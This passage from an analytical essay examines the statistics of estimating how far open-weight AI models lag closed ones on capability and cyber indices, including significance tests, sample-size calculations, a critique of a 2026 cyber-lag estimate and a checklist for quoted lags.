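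Even that assumes the blocks are independent and complete, but the period cuts two of them short. DeepSeek-V3.2 already held the record before 1 January, and Kimi K2.6 still held it on 28 May.

### When two lags are different

Two lags with standard errors s₁ and s₂ differ by more than random error would usually produce if

|lag₁ − lag₂| > 1.64 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

This is a test at the 10% level, which matches the 90% intervals used so far. It assumes both lags use the same match rule and the same kind of average.

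In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months and described it as slightly more than the three months it had reported in October 2025. The October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, so the increase was only about half a month, and the October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months includes the later value. The later estimate also has its own error, which makes the difference even less clear.

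The October interval implies a standard error of 1.3 months, and the budget above gives 1.1 months for May. The standard error of the change is therefore 1.7 months, and an increase would have to be at least 2.8 months to pass the test. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of 2.3 months to a rise of 3.3 months. The two estimates also averaged the lag in different ways, so even a real difference of half a month would be hard to interpret.

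Mozilla reported a score gap of five ECI points on 1 September 2026 alongside Epoch AI's average of eight. A one-day gap rises and falls with each release, so the difference between these figures is not reliable evidence that the gap narrowed by three points. Between January and May, the daily gap ranged from 6.0 to 9.5 points. The September gap was only one point below that range, and it came soon after two major open-weight releases, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

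AISI has a better case that the lag in hacking skills has changed. It put the lag at six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. The two ranges overlap, but neither is a confidence interval, so the overlap is little evidence either way. Testing for a change requires an estimate of how much the lag normally varies from one release to the next.

Two sets of release-day lags give a rough idea of how much lags vary between models. The lags that Raschka found for Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have a standard deviation of 1.0 months. The lags by exact score for the three open-weight models that set ECI records in early 2026 have a standard deviation of 1.5 months.

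AISI tested two open-weight models in 2026 and did not publish the number for 2025. If it also tested two in 2025, the standard error of the change is 1.0 to 1.5 months. The midpoints of the ranges fell from 8 months to 5.5, a change of 1.7 to 2.5 standard errors. That exceeds the threshold of 1.64, but only narrowly at the lower end, and the threshold should be higher with so few models.

The evidence that the lag has shrunk is stronger for narrow tasks alone, where the two models' average lag was 3.5 months less than the 2025 midpoint. There is no sign that it has shrunk on the simulated networks, where both models were about seven months behind or more.

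AISI later added one more release in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 represents the closed frontier of June, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was four to five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. One model on new tests isn't enough to tell whether the lag on simulated networks has fallen from seven months.

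### How many releases it takes to detect a one-month change

Suppose the average lag really changes by δ months between two periods, and individual release-day lags have a standard deviation of σ months. To have an 80% chance of finding the change at the 5% level, each period needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

follower releases. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

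For a one-month change, n is about 16 if σ is 1.0 and 35 if σ is 1.5. Open-weight models set six ECI records between late May 2025 and late April 2026, or about one every two months. At that rate, 16 releases would take almost three years and 35 would take more than six. The analyst needs that many releases both before and after the change.

A slide in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists 18 key open-weight models from February 2023 to August 2026, but even the more favourable calculation needs 32. Including minor models would increase n, but most of them don't advance the frontier, so they add no new information about its lag.

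With a more realistic three releases in each period, the lag would have to change by 2.3 to 3.4 months to be detected 80% of the time, so published changes of a month or less are almost always too small to interpret. Testing models on more benchmarks lowers this threshold only to the extent that score errors cause the variation between releases.

### Epoch AI's October 2026 cyber estimate

The same questions can be put to a study that has so far come up only in passing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the lag on the Cyber ECI, a version of the index for hacking skills. Epoch AI published it on 16 October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind it:

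| Model | Released | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 165 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |

The summary places GLM-5.3 "roughly" where closed models were, but gives no margin or significance test for a match. By exact score, GLM-5.3 had matched GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview.

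Other evaluators could reasonably choose a different match. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) likens GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build complete, working cyberattacks on their own. The two models can match on this one important ability and still differ by five points on the index.

**Score errors.** The general index contains almost no hacking tests, so Epoch AI added 34 cyber benchmarks and refitted it to produce the Cyber ECI. A model can get a Cyber ECI score even if it has too few results for a general one, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

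The estimate of six to seven months comes without an error range, but a related estimate suggests how wide one might be. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) used an earlier version of the index, with about 15 benchmarks, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Distance from a trend line is not the same as a lag, and the newer index has more data, but an error of several months is possible on this kind of scale.

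In this case, though, a moderate error in GLM-5.3's score would still leave it between the best closed models of March and April, because the best closed score rose by eight points between those months and GLM-5.3 falls in the middle of that jump. If GLM-5.3 were really only as good as GPT-5.4, it would have a 7–16% chance of scoring three or more points higher. If it were really as good as Mythos Preview, it would have a 1–5% chance of scoring five or more points lower. These figures assume that the standard error of a difference between two models is 2 to 3 points, somewhat more than on the general index.

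The estimate is based on only one release, GLM-5.3. If release-day lags vary by 1.0 to 1.5 months, as in the examples above, one model's lag is weak evidence of the usual lag in hacking skills.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, 7.4 months before the estimate came out, and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 5.8 months before. The six to seven months are therefore a running lag, counted up to the estimate's publication in October. Counting to the release of GLM-5.3 in August gives 3.3 to 5.9 months, depending on the exact release day and whether the count starts from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

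This could explain most of the apparent disagreement with CAISI, which put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. The same model, with the same abilities, can be four months behind in August and six months behind in October.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so a count based on public access has to leave it out. Leaving it out matters less here because GPT-5.5, which was available to the public in the same month, also scored higher than GLM-5.3.

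The range from six to seven months reflects GLM-5.3's position between closed models from March and April. It would be just as narrow if the scores were twice as noisy. A reasonable reading is that the best open-weight model in mid-October had roughly the hacking skills of closed models from that spring, and that it had been about three to six months behind when it came out. The running lag was soon out of date, because Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later and AISI found that model comparable to a closed one from June.

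### A checklist for quoted lags

- **Models and scores:** Which groups does the estimate compare, on which test or index, and do all the scores come from the same version of it?
- **Match rule:** How close did the follower have to come, and what is the lag by exact score?
- **Start of the count:** Does it start with the matched model or with the first better one, and on the day of its announcement or of public access?
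- **End of the count:** Is it the follower's release day or a later date? If it is later, how old was the follower's model by then?
- **Score errors:** What is the standard error of the difference between the follower and the leader's nearest models, in points and in months?
- **Number of releases:** How many follower models determine the result, and how would it change if one of them had come out a month later?
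- **Unmatched scores:** If the estimate is an average of past waits, does it include the leader's models that nobody has matched yet?
- **Meaning of the range:** Is it a confidence interval, the difference between two kinds of test, or the time between two of the leader's releases?
- **Changes over time:** Do both lags use the same rules and the same kind of average, and is the change large compared with its standard error?
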